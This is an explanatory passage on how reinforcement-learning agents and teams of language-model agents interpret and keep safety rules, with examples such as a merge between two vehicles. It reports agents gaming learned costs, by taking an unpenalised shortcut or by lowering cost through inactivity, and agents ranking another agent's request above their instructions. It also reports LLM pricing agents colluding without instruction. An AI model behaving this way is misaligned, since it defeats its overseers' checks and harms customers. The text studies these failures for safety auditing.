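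Some of the lost reward had come from breaking the constraint, so false alarms can't explain all of it. But in one navigation task, the method cut another algorithm's reward from 0.61 to 0.02, with a cost of zero. The first algorithm kept a reward of 0.35 and was still safe, so safe behaviour could earn much more than 0.02 in that task. The researchers asked for caution because safety was poor when they didn't.

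Too high a λ can have the same effect as false alarms, even when the cost is right. Shmueli and Shperberg trained teams of eight to fight simulated battles with different fixed values of λ:

| λ | Average cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.28 | 63 per cent |
| 1 | 1.75 | 97 per cent |
| 5 | 8.00 | None |

With a λ of 5, the agents learned to avoid combat. The coded cost counts units lost in battle, but it also counts surviving units if enemies remain at the end. This team, the most heavily penalised, therefore never won and incurred the maximum cost.

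### A lower cost without better driving

Agents can also lower their cost by doing less, which an average cost may conceal. *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) examined this with single simulated cars. It used CLIP, a pretrained model that scores how well an image matches a sentence. Images that matched desirable descriptions earned the car a bonus, while images that matched undesirable ones, such as a racing car about to hit a barrier, could raise λ slightly. The coded cost of a collision stayed the same, so this isn't a case of agents exploiting a learned cost, but the study is relevant because it investigated why the cost fell.

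The researchers compared cars trained with and without CLIP in three driving settings. Traffic density and map size increased from Easy to Hard. Each method had three to ten training runs per setting, with 50 test episodes per run. A catastrophe was an episode whose cost was more than four times the budget.

| Setting | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP | 95 per cent interval for the change, in percentage points |
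|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0 per cent | 32.7 per cent | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Medium | 26.0 per cent | 28.0 per cent | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 31.6 per cent | 19.4 per cent | −21.8 to −3.2 |

Testing only the Hard setting would have suggested a clear success. Even there, 28.6 per cent of episodes with CLIP had no cost but very little reward, compared with 5.2 per cent without it, so some of the cars may just have been less active. Average reward also improved, so inactivity probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because repeating the training with the same settings changed the catastrophe rate by about 7 to 8 percentage points.

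Tetteh and Fleming then tested in a racing simulator whether CLIP's scores gave any warning of a collision. In the 1 to 40 steps before contact, none of the scores rose, and on average they were lower than at other times. Yet a confidence measure based on the same scores was fairly good at identifying moments when the car was already touching a barrier. A test on collision images could therefore have suggested that CLIP recognised danger, even though its scores gave no advance warning.

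CLIP also had a negligible effect on λ. When the researchers removed its contribution and recalculated λ from the training records, λ changed by at most 0.00036. The method averaged the scores over whole episodes before using them, so it would have lost the timing of even a perfect detector's warnings.

In the racing simulator, the cars did not complete even one of the track's seven stages in any of the 1,000 test episodes. Across six groups of cars, average cost rose almost in proportion to distance travelled, with a correlation of 0.98. The lack of progress was hard to see in the training records because the rewards included CLIP's bonus. One method's average reward was 31.8 late in training but only 0.06 in tests without the bonus. Anyone who adds a learned signal to the reward should therefore report the reward without it, along with a direct measure of progress such as deliveries completed.

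### Checks to run while the agents train

At regular intervals, the person who gave the rule should judge a random sample of journeys by the current agents. If one journey in 20 contains a violation that the learned cost misses, a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one in 100 does, the sample must be 299 journeys to give the same chance. The tester should plot the average cost under the person's judgements and the average learned cost over time. A growing gap between them is a reason to pause training, even if the learned cost is within budget.

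These labels can also be used to adjust λ, in place of the real costs that Shmueli and Shperberg took from their simulator. Their analysis then provides a simple check on the whole training run:

average cost above budget ≤ rise in λ / (step size × number of rounds)

If λ rises from 0 to 5 over 1,000 rounds with a step size of 0.01, the journeys that people labelled went over budget by at most 0.5 on average. If λ keeps rising at a steady rate, the learned cost may be missing a violation completely, or the agents may be unable to meet the budget. A step size that is too small can also cause a long rise, so the tester should look at the journeys before deciding on the cause.

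Auditing journeys with high rewards and low predicted costs can catch missed violations while they are still rare, because the profitable ones should collect there. Suppose the robots take the shortcut on ten of 1,000 journeys and the safe route on the rest. A random sample of 20 journeys has only an 18 per cent chance of including a shortcut. If the tester sorts the journeys whose predicted cost is within budget by reward, all ten shortcuts come first. This audit should supplement the random sample, because it can't show how common a violation is. Some of the most rewarding journeys may also be clever but permitted.

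*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* runs the current policy in a learned simulator and randomly varies its actions, which produces unsafe situations that are missing from the recordings. A tester could use the same technique to find high-reward behaviour that the agents haven't yet adopted, and have people judge it. The paper's system uses its generated cost function to decide which of these situations are unsafe, so without human labels it would overlook whatever that function misses.

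When someone finds a missed violation, the tester should add it to the training data, together with similar journeys that the rule permits, and retrain the cost. If the model learns only from the violation, it may start to penalise everything near the shortcut. The tester should also keep the earlier examples, so that fixing one error doesn't bring back another.

The same paper describes a useful standard for accepting a new cost function. The function must first catch every known unsafe example (up to 100 per task), and the share of safe examples it flags must then fall within a range chosen in advance. If it fails either test, the language model receives the results and tries again. Skipping this process made the agents less safe. A function that catches all 100 examples could still miss about 3 per cent of violations of the same kind, and the result shows little about violations of other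 kinds. The list of known violations should therefore grow with every audit.

When training resumes, the agents may find the error that gives the next-highest reward. If a second shortcut gives a reward of 11 and its learned cost is also too low, the robots may switch to it as soon as the first shortcut's cost is corrected. The tester should repeat the audit after each correction and check the scale of the new costs, because the same budget may now allow a different number of breaches. When the audits stop finding missed violations, the tester should freeze both the cost and the policies and ask the person to judge one more random sample that has not been used for retraining.

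## Groups of language-model agents that read the rule themselves

Freezing a learned cost fixes one interpretation of the rule for the whole team. If that cost treats a car as overtaking until it has passed the last lorry in a line, every car trained on it will stay in the overtaking lane between lorries. The cars will behave alike, even if the person who gave the rule objects.

Teams of language-model agents can work without a learned cost, so nobody has to build one and training can't exploit it. Each agent receives the rule in its prompt, the written instructions it starts from, and works out what the rule requires as it goes along. But agents may interpret the rule differently, so the team can fail even when each agent follows a sensible interpretation.

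### Two vehicles at a merge

Suppose two lanes narrow to one. One language model drives a van in one lane, and another drives a car in the other. They can't communicate, and both prompts contain the rule "At the merge, yield to the vehicle that is ahead". The van is 40 metres from the merge at 10 metres per second, and the car is 60 metres away at 20 metres per second. The vehicle "ahead" could be the van, which is nearer, or the car, which will arrive first, after 3 seconds against the van's 4.

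| | Car reads "ahead" as nearer | Car reads "ahead" as arriving first |
|---|---|---|
| Van reads "ahead" as nearer | Van goes, car waits | Both go |
| Van reads "ahead" as arriving first | Both wait | Car goes, van waits |

If the vehicles read the rule the same way, both get through, in one order or the other. If they read it differently, both stop or neither slows down. In all four cases, each vehicle complies with the rule as it reads it.

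Counting violations is a poor way to measure this. When both vehicles go, a judge who takes "ahead" to mean nearer will blame the car, while one who takes it to mean arriving first will blame the van. When both wait, neither judge finds a violation, because whichever vehicle had to yield did so. The two could wait at the merge indefinitely at zero cost, so a tester should count standstills as well as violations.

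Suppose the person meant "nearer", and each vehicle independently reads the rule that way 90 per cent of the time. Both then follow the intended reading at 81 per cent of such merges and the other reading at 1 per cent. At the remaining 18 per cent their readings differ, and half of those end with both vehicles going. A shared learned cost with the same 90 per cent chance of being right would never produce a mismatch, but it would have a 10 per cent chance of getting the order wrong at every merge. Ten agents reading the rule separately would all agree only about 35 per cent of the time.

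It also matters whether each agent reads the rule the same way every time. If the van always reads "ahead" one way and the car always reads it the other way, the pair will fail every time they meet in this kind of merge, and somebody will soon notice. If each agent decides the meaning anew each time, the failures will be scattered across all pairs and may look like random error. Repeating one merge many times with the same two agents would show which is happening.

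Using the same model in both vehicles should make their readings more alike, but a van told to deliver parcels on time might still interpret "ahead" differently from a car told to give its passengers a smooth ride. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, also warn of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. A team of identical models may therefore share a misreading that no member is likely to catch, much like a team with one learned cost.

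### What studies of failing groups measured

The merge isolates one cause of failure. Records of real teams are messier, and most studies of them have no separate category for misread rules.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents, using more than 200 tasks and six expert annotators. According to the conference version, they developed their list of failures from 150 traces (step-by-step records of what the agents wrote and did), and the full dataset has more than 1,600. The list has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results.

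Its labels include disobeying the task specification, losing the conversation history, failing to ask for clarification and ignoring another agent's input. These distinctions are useful, but none of the labels means that an agent misread its instructions. An agent that disobeys a specification may have misunderstood it, or may have understood it and done something else.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares this list with failures among agents that each keep a private context. Losing the shared history and resetting the conversation do not apply to these agents, because they have no shared process to lose. Disobeying the specification has a close counterpart, "scope distortion", which the paper classes as more severe when agents are separate. If that is right, giving each vehicle its own context removes some kinds of forgetting but makes an agent more likely to work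 from the wrong version of its task.

More recently, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters debate questions about medicine, finance, coding, ethics and other subjects before answering. The groups answered wrongly in 3,543 of 7,300 attempts, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 wrong attempts that lasted more than one round.

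Language models did most of the labelling. They summarised each failed debate, proposed descriptions of what had gone wrong and sorted these into categories. One debate could receive several labels. Three people then annotated each of 200 randomly chosen failures, at first without seeing the categories. About 93 per cent of the errors they described fitted one of the detailed labels. When they chose labels from the list, their selections overlapped by 0.73 on a scale where 1 means identical. The automatic labels scored 0.84 against the people's agreed labels on a different measure, F1. The automatic labels seem reliable enough for comparing broad types of failure, but less reliable for counting a rare one.

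Errors of reasoning or task understanding were equally common in failed and successful debates, appearing in 35 per cent of each. The largest difference was in what Pitre and colleagues call persistent wrong framing, in which a group keeps approaching the question in the wrong way. This appeared in 60 per cent of failed debates and 8 per cent of successful ones. Agreeing too early appeared in 71 per cent of failures and 20 per cent of successes. Groups corrected a misread question or a mismatch between interpretations relatively easily, as long as they had not yet settled on a shared answer.

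Some of this contrast follows from the definitions. A debate that ends with the wrong answer has failed to recover from whatever went wrong, so failures of recovery unsurprisingly appeared in about 95 per cent of failed debates. For the comparison, the researchers hid the outcome from the model that labelled errors. This helps, but a model that can identify the right answer can often predict how the debate ended.

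Their figures on majorities are less open to this objection, because they depend only on the answers:

| | All datasets | Ethics questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first majority, right final answer | 20.7 per cent of debates | 3.3 per cent |
| Wrong first majority, wrong final answer | 40.6 per cent | 26.3 per cent |
| Right first majority, right final answer | 35.0 per cent | 58.3 per cent |
| Right first majority, wrong final answer | 3.6 per cent | 12.3 per cent |

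Across all datasets, groups that started with a wrong majority ended up right about one time in three. The ethics questions come closest to judging whether behaviour breaks a rule. On those questions, groups that started with a wrong majority ended up right only one time in nine, and groups that started with a right majority lost that majority about one time in six.

Discussion can therefore lead agents to agree on one reading, but that reading may be wrong. Agreement might be enough for the van and the car, since both get through whichever goes first. It would not be enough for "Do not alarm the customers", because a team of shop robots could agree on a reading that the owner would reject. To keep minority readings from disappearing, a designer could have each agent write down its reading before it sees the others'.

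Increasing the number of agents from three to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and the groups suppressed correct minority answers more often. Letting agents look up evidence cut failures on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. For a rule, the nearest equivalent to that evidence would probably be a record of cases the rule-giver has already judged, but the experiment didn't test this.

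Teams whose agents all ran the same model had fewer communication failures but failed to recover more often. This fits the trade-off at the merge, where identical models are more likely to match but less likely to detect an error they all share.

### When an agent understands the rule and breaks it

The van might also read "ahead" exactly as the car does but go anyway because another agent has asked it to hurry. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such conflicts in *Diagnose, Localize, Align*. Each agent in their systems has a system instruction that sets its role and limits and should take precedence over requests from users or other agents. They examined failures in which an agent puts a lower-ranking request first.

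To measure it, a language model writes a new rubric for each query that gives the system instruction priority. A second model scores the agent from 1 to 5 on how well it pursues the goal, keeps to its role, stays within what it knows and obeys explicit constraints, and the four scores are averaged. Wan and colleagues report that scores fell when instructions conflicted while the agents' general ability stayed intact, which suggests that the agents had trouble ranking the instructions rather than understanding them.

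An average score can hide poor rule-following. An agent that scores 5 on three measures but 1 on obeying constraints averages 4, the same as an agent that scores 4 on all four. Someone checking a safety rule should look at the constraint score alone.

The researchers also compared how the models' attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier words when producing the next one, changed between conflicting and compatible instructions. The largest changes were in the middle layers, around layers 19 to 23 of one model and 18 to 22 of another. Retraining only such layers raised one team's score on medical questions by 5.6 per cent. The abstract presents this gain as better compliance with the order of instructions, but elsewhere the paper reports the same figure as accuracy. Compliance and accuracy may well rise together, but an agent can answer a medical question correctly while breaking its instructions.

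This kind of retraining wouldn't help two vehicles that read "ahead" differently, because both already give the rule priority. It is therefore worth finding out which fault has occurred before trying to repair it. One way is to copy the agent as it was at the moment of failure and question the copy, so that the questions don't affect the agent that is still working:

| Ask the copy | What a bad answer suggests |
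|---|---|
| "Which rules apply to you here?" | The agent has lost the rule or never received it |
| "How far away is each vehicle, and how fast is it going?" | It lacks a fact or has it wrong |
| "Van at 40 metres, car at 60 but faster: which one is ahead?" | It has a different reading |
| "What should you do now?" | If the answer is right but the agent did something else, it ignored the rule or put another instruction first |

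The answers are evidence of how a model interprets the rule, but not proof, because the definition it gives may not be what guided its driving. Its actions in several merges are better evidence, and the copy's answers are most useful when they predict those actions.

### The claim that agents interpret shared goals differently

Acharya (2026) argues in *Semantic Consensus* that differing interpretations of a shared objective are a primary cause of failure in business systems. On this account, each agent interprets the objective in light of its own context, which includes its instructions, tools and conversation history. Acharya calls the resulting differences semantic intent divergence. In the main example, a support agent settles a complaint with a refund while a compliance agent places a hold on the same customer's account. Each agent has acted correctly on what it knows, but the company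 has issued a refund on a held account.

The danger is real, but the two agents in the example could agree completely about refunds and holds and still conflict because neither knows what the other is doing. The formal definition doesn't require different interpretations either. It covers any two plans whose combined result is contradictory, impossible under the company's procedures or against its policies. That includes two agents that reserve 50 and 40 units from a stock of 60, even if they interpret their instructions identically. The definition also misses some real differences in interpretation, such as when two drivers disagree about what "ahead" means but the nearer vehicle also happens to arrive first.

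Acharya reports a conflict rate of 25.9 per cent over 600 runs. The runs used a program that imitated how agents interact in three frameworks, without any language models, and a fifth of the tasks were designed to make conflicts likely. The rate therefore reflects how the simulation was set up and does not measure how often real agents diverge.

The paper proposes that agents declare their plans so that software can check them for conflicts before anyone acts. In the simulation, this completed every workflow, meaning that each reached a valid end with no unresolved conflict. Yet the software detected only 65.2 per cent of the conflicts, and I can't see how every workflow ended with no unresolved conflict if it missed about a third of them. Only 27.9 per cent of its alarms were correct, even with a shared vocabulary that let it treat "approve" and "approved" as the same state. Without the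 vocabulary, the share was 28.7 per cent.

Checking plans before acting may still be a good idea. If both vehicles at the merge declared "I will go first", they would discover the conflict whatever each meant by "ahead". But this would only catch the conflict between their actions, and their disagreement about what "ahead" means would remain at the next merge.

Later work has made the evidence look stronger than it is by presenting one finding as two. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) attribute to Cemri and colleagues the finding that 79 per cent of failures come from specification and coordination. They then cite Acharya for the claim that "production-focused analyses" of semantic intent divergence reinforced it. But Acharya quotes the 79 per cent from earlier work and adds only simulated runs.

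In Acharya's figures, misalignment between agents made up 36.9 per cent of failures and poor verification 21.3 per cent, which leaves about 42 per cent for system design. The 79 per cent appears to be everything except verification. It therefore includes failures unrelated to how agents interpreted a goal, such as repeating a step or losing the conversation history.

Both papers also state that such systems fail at rates of 41 to 87 per cent "in production", but Cemri and colleagues got their results by running frameworks on coding, mathematics and general-purpose tasks, not by observing companies' daily operations. The figures in circulation don't measure separate readings, so they don't show whether these are rare.

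A proper measurement would have to keep the agents' information constant. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov make this point about comparing ways of organising a team, where an apparent gain from better coordination may come from extra information. Likewise, if the van can see the car's speed but not vice versa, the two vehicles may act differently even though they agree on what "ahead" means.

### How small changes of wording affect a group

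Agents in a team don't always receive a rule in the same words. A coordinating agent may summarise it for the others, or two departments may write their own versions. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) measured how much such rewording affects single agents. They made about 11,150 variants of 1,530 questions. Some variants paraphrased the question or swapped in synonyms, while others changed the order or layout or added distracting material. The researchers matched the two kinds by the severity of the change.

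Across ten language models, rewording made answers inconsistent about 20 percentage points more often than changes in presentation did. Without the Qwen models, the difference was about 11 points. Part of the difference may be legitimate, since a paraphrase can shift the meaning slightly and a different answer may then be right.

Agents given a reworded question usually took the same first action as they did with the original wording, but their reasoning began to diverge at the second step. A test that compared only the first actions of two agents with differently worded rules could therefore miss the later divergence. The simplest precaution is to give every agent the rule in identical words and forbid coordinating agents from summarising it.

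Giving every agent the same wording removes one source of mismatch, but the choice of words can still push the whole group in one direction. The clearest evidence comes from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which language-model agents set prices for competing sellers and quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the study tested whether this would happen without anyone instructing or intending the agents to collude. Earlier research had found similar behaviour in simpler programs that learn prices by trial and error.

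Harmless-looking phrases in the prompt substantially affected how far prices rose. Fish and colleagues traced part of the behaviour to the agents' concern about starting a price war, and they found similar results in auctions. They still report the effect of wording in an August 2026 version of the paper.

A made-up example shows how a phrase could have this effect. Two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them £6, to 100 customers a day. If both charge £10, they share the customers and earn £200 each. A seller who cuts to £9 takes every customer and earns £300 that day. If the rival matches the cut the next morning, both earn £150 a day from then on. After three days, the seller who cut first has earned £600, the same as if both had stayed at £10, and every day after that it earns £50 less than it would have. An agent told to "maximise profit" might cut its price, while one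 told to "maximise long-run profit" would probably hold. The person who added "long-run" may only have wanted to discourage rash decisions.

The study is evidence that wording changes what a group does, but not that the agents misread a rule, because the phrases may have changed their strategy instead. A rule against collusion would directly raise the question of how agents interpret it. "Do not collude with other sellers" could forbid agreements between sellers, or keeping prices high together by any means. Two agents that never exchange a message and never cut their prices comply with the rule on the first reading but break it on the second. Both agents may well interpret the rule the same way, but differently from what the rule-giver intended.

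The second reading is also a joint constraint, since one seller can't keep the market's prices high alone. A reviewer who checks each agent's prompt and decisions separately could find nothing wrong. So anyone who deploys pricing agents should test them together in a simulated market, using the exact prompts, and repeat the test after every change to the wording or the model.

### Getting agents to use the same reading

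The simplest remedy for the merge is to tell both drivers which reading to use. *Not What You Meant* tested whether models can follow this sort of instruction in formal logic, where "not" has several established definitions. *Not What You Meant* (2026) gave three models small logic programs and named the definition to apply. In some programs all four definitions led to the same answer. In three other groups of programs the answer depended on the definition:

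| Model | Accuracy where the definitions agree | Accuracy where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 65 per cent | 62 to 72 per cent |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 81 per cent | 35 to 52 per cent |
| Llama3-8B | 78 per cent | 30 to 51 per cent |

The two models that did best on programs where the definition of "not" made no difference did worst on programs where it did. Program size explained almost none of this, so the models weren't just struggling with harder problems. They seem to have kept using a habitual meaning of "not" despite the instruction. These models are fairly small, and logic programs are very different from traffic, so stronger models may follow a named reading of "ahead" much more reliably. Checking this requires merges where the nearer vehicle doesn't arrive first, because a test without them would have ranked these models in the wrong order.

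Another option is to restrict agents to words that tests show they use in the same way. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) trained two copies of a small model to moderate content with six terms: harmful, misleading, sensitive, spam, benign and escalate. Each copy learned from a different set of 150 examples, so that the two would apply the terms differently. When the researchers compared the copies on a set of test cases, only "benign" and "sensitive" were used similarly enough to pass. Limiting the agents to those two terms cut disagreement on new cases from 5.3 to 2.6 per cent.

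The new cases came from only 50 events, so the exact reduction is uncertain. The restriction also stopped the agents from using "harmful", which is probably the word that a moderation rule most needs, and "escalate", which they might have used to call in a person. When a term in a rule fails, it is better to have somebody define it than to remove it.

A designer could also tell every agent to follow the ordinary meaning of the words. A good argument for this when agents can't communicate is that they all have the same sentence, but each has to infer the rule's purpose from its own context, and those inferences may differ. As an invented example, suppose there are two possible readings under each approach, and each agent has a 95 per cent chance of choosing the more common literal reading but only an 80 per cent chance of choosing the more common purpose-based one. Two agents would then mismatch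 9.5 per cent of the time if they read literally and 32 per cent of the time if they considered purpose. The argument depends on literal readings being more uniform in practice.

It would also need an explicit instruction on how to interpret the rule, because the five models that He and colleagues tested on Anthropic's principles tended to read rules broadly without one.

Reading a rule literally settles disputes about its purpose but doesn't resolve ambiguous words. It doesn't help the van and the car, for example, because "nearer" and "arriving first" are both ordinary meanings of "ahead". It can also lead the whole group to make the same mistake, as when no car moves over for a vehicle stopped on the hard shoulder.

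So literal reading works well when agents mainly need to act alike, as in Hart's example of which side of the road to drive on. When the rule's purpose matters, the rule-giver has to write the important exceptions into the rule so that a literal reader will apply them too.

For the merge, rewording the rule is better than adding any general instruction about how to interpret it. "Yield to the vehicle that will reach the merge first at its current speed" removes the ambiguity in "ahead". Ordinary code should calculate the arrival times and send the same ones to both vehicles. The rule also needs a tie-break for vehicles that would arrive at almost the same time, such as letting the one in the left lane go first.

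The new wording then needs testing on pairs of agents, with each agent taking both roles and the nearer vehicle arriving second. If the old wording leads to mismatched readings at 18 per cent of merges and the new one at 9.5 per cent, a tester needs about 250 merges with each wording to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

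## Acting when the meaning of the rule stays uncertain

Rewording the rule works in the merge example because somebody noticed beforehand that "ahead" has two meanings. Agents will also meet cases that nobody foresaw, when there is no time to rewrite the rule. If several readings are still possible, an agent can ask the rule-giver, refrain from acting, choose an action that every reading allows, or act on the reading the rule-giver most likely meant.

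All of these are harder in a group. At the merge, the car is 3 seconds away and the van 4, so neither can wait for a person to answer. If both refrain, nobody gets through. The same happens if each looks for an action that every reading allows, because both readings of "ahead" allow waiting. If each vehicle works out the most likely meaning separately, they may choose different ones. Refraining can also do harm. For example, a robot that lets go of a payload while two others are still pushing may tip it over.

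Asking a person to clarify a rule takes time, and it can leave the team following two readings of the rule if, for example, one robot asks whether it may pass close to a shelf and only that robot hears the answer. The answer has to reach every agent, and they should all switch to it together. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) tested a language model that interprets instructions for a team of robots and asks the person when they are ambiguous. Among 90 test commands, it misclassified only highly ambiguous ones. Human involvement made the team more adaptable, but it took time and made planning less certain.

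Inferring a rule's meaning is safer if it is done once for the whole team. *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) distills a large language model's reasoning into one small network that every robot can run on board. But as with any team of identical models, if one robot misread a rule, the others would misread it in the same way.

### The average and the worst case over readings

Suppose a team works under the rule "Avoid the blue circles", and one route passes close to a circle without touching it. There is a probability of 0.7 that the rule forbids only contact, in which case the route costs 0. There is a probability of 0.3 that it forbids coming near, in which case each journey costs 5. The budget is 2 per journey. The average over the readings is

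0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.5

which fits the budget. The worst case is 5, which does not.

Unlike an ordinary expected cost, the 1.5 doesn't average out over more journeys or more robots. If a robot had a 30 per cent chance of skidding into the circle on each journey, 1,000 journeys would cost about 1,500. But the rule-giver's meaning doesn't change from one journey to the next, so 1,000 journeys cost either nothing or 5,000.

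Using the average is reasonable when a breach does little harm and somebody will soon notice and correct it. However, the average depends on the probability assigned to each reading, which is often a guess. If the stricter reading had a probability above 0.4 instead of 0.3, the average would also exceed the budget. The worst case is a better guide when the harm is severe or permanent and the team has a tolerable alternative. Using the worst case requires a limit on which readings count, because somebody can always think of one that forbids everything.

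The team could also limit how often the robots use the route. If the robots use it on two journeys in five and take a detour otherwise, their average cost is at most 2 under either reading. That may be acceptable when the harm builds up slowly, as with wear to the floor paint, but not when one close pass could injure somebody.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, discuss the same choice for a robot that is unsure of its reward. They point out that planning for the average is equivalent to planning with a single averaged reward, so the robot behaves as if it had no doubt at all. Planning for the worst case has a different problem, which is that the answer can depend on where the scale of rewards starts. Consider two routes whose rewards differ between two readings:

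| | Reading A | Reading B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Route 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Route 1, measured from Route 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Route 2, measured from Route 1 | −6 | 2 | −6 |

The upper half of the table favours Route 2 and the lower half favours Route 1, although the difference between the routes under each reading is the same in both halves. Costs are easier to handle, because a cost of 0 means "permitted" under every reading, which gives a natural starting point. But their scales still matter. If one reading assigns a cost of 1 to a breach and another assigns 50, the second will nearly always determine the worst case.

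A planner that assumes the worst reading of a rule can choose that reading once for a whole journey or again at every step. Choosing at every step is more cautious, and the total penalty may be higher than under any single reading. It was still much more robust in the researchers' tests. They suspect this is because they had only a sample of possible rewards, and one sampled reward rarely captures the worst case for every type of terrain at once.

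### A stated objective as evidence of intent

Both criteria need a list of readings, and the average also needs the probability of each. Inverse reward design is a method for working these out. It treats the reward a designer writes down as an observation about what she wants, "rather than the definition" of it.

In the paper's example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. A robot that treats her reward as a definition may drive straight through lava. Inverse reward design assumes instead that Alice chose her reward because it leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

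P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the value, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in that training environment. The number β says how reliably Alice chooses well. At 0 she picks a reward at random. Dividing by the total over all the rewards she could have written turns these values into probabilities, and Bayes' rule then reverses the direction:

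P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

Alice's training environment contained no lava, so any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. Her reward therefore gives no evidence about lava, so the robot should stay uncertain about it.

The method was designed for numerical rewards, but the reasoning carries over to sentences. Suppose the rule-giver first tried "Avoid the blue circles" on a test floor, where the robots took it to mean "do not touch". She could have changed it to "Stay a metre away from the blue circles", and she didn't. If the test floor had a route close to a circle, the robots used it under her wording and would have taken the detour under the other. To someone who minds only contact, the close route is worth 1 more than the detour. To someone who minds closeness, it is worth 4 less, because the cost of 5 outweighs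 the gain of 1. With β = 1, the formula gives:

| | Close route on the test floor | No close route |
|---|---|---|
| Chance she keeps "Avoid" if she minds only contact | 73 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Chance she keeps "Avoid" if she minds closeness | 1.8 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Probability of the stricter reading before | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the stricter reading after | 0.01 | 0.30 |

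If she watched robots pass close to circles and did not change the rule, the average cost of the route falls from 1.5 to about 0.05. If the test floor had no route close to circles, her choice of words is no evidence either way. Anyone using this kind of inference should therefore record which situations the rule-giver had seen when she settled on the wording.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in small grid worlds. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of the test map was lava. Robots that combined the method with worst-case planning reliably avoided the lava in the simple versions, where they had a marker for each type of terrain. They did worse when software first sorted the terrain into dirt, grass and target, because inferring rewards from behaviour planned on those labels is harder than working from the raw sensor readings. No people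 wrote the stated rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model fits real designers' mistakes.

The researchers note that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will miss good things, such as a pot of gold. The method also fails if nothing on the list of possible rewards is close to the true one. Under Rule 264, for example, a car that returns to the left lane in every gap satisfies all three of the readings set out earlier, but it may end up weaving between lorries. If the rule-giver most wanted to prevent weaving, caution over those three readings gives no protection against it.

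More evidence can narrow the list of possible meanings. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines them as evidence of one true reward. A rule-giver could likewise write one sentence for the corridor and another for the shop floor. The method assumes that she wrote each sentence independently, so if she reused the first sentence for every place, it would count one piece of evidence several times.

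### Inferring intent from a choice of words

Grice's account of implication depends on similar reasoning, since listeners consider why a speaker said one thing and not another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to mathematical models of this process. The models start with a literal listener, who knows only what the words mean. A speaker chooses words that would give this listener the right idea, and a second listener infers the speaker's meaning from that choice. For example, "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would normally have said so.

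To see how such a model would treat a rule, suppose people can say either "Do not touch the circles" or "Keep a metre away from the circles". Half of them mind only contact, and the other half want distance. Those who mind only contact say "Do not touch the circles", while those who want distance could truthfully give either rule, since they also don't want the circles touched.

1. A literal listener who hears "Do not touch" gives each intention a probability of 50 per cent. One who hears "Keep a metre away" is certain that the speaker wants distance.
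2. Speakers choose each sentence in proportion to how well it conveys their intention to that listener. Someone who wants distance therefore says "Keep a metre away" twice as often as "Do not touch", so they say "Do not touch" one time in three.
3. The second listener hears "Do not touch" and calculates the probability that the speaker minds only contact as 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75 per cent.

The extra 25 percentage points come entirely from the sentence that the speaker didn't use.

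### When the speaker is modelled wrongly

That step depends on an accurate model of the speaker. If people who want distance say each sentence half the time, the right answer is 67 per cent. If they always say "Do not touch" because it is shorter, the right answer is 50 per cent, and the listener is overconfident at 75 per cent.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied this kind of error in robots that learn from demonstrations. A literal person takes any good path to a goal, while a pedagogic person picks the most informative one, for instance by walking on the grass to show that it is allowed. A literal robot assumes it is watching a literal person, and a pedagogic robot assumes it is watching a pedagogic person. If a literal person happens to stay on the pavement, the pedagogic robot will be too sure that grass is forbidden.

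They prove that the results always rank in this order, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. Pedagogic person and pedagogic robot
2. Pedagogic person and literal robot
3. Literal person and literal robot
4. Literal person and pedagogic robot

Three comparisons prove the ranking of the four pairs. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a pedagogic robot as with a literal one, because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for that person. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal person. A literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot is the best partner for that person. So if a designer doesn't know which kind of person the robot will meet, wrongly assuming the person is pedagogic is at least as bad as wrongly assuming the person is literal.

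Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations from 60 people who had moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each colour either safe or dangerous. The literal people earned points only for their own moves. The teachers knew that a learner would watch them, and they also earned the learner's points. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers, as the proof predicts. With teachers, the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot, but not significantly.

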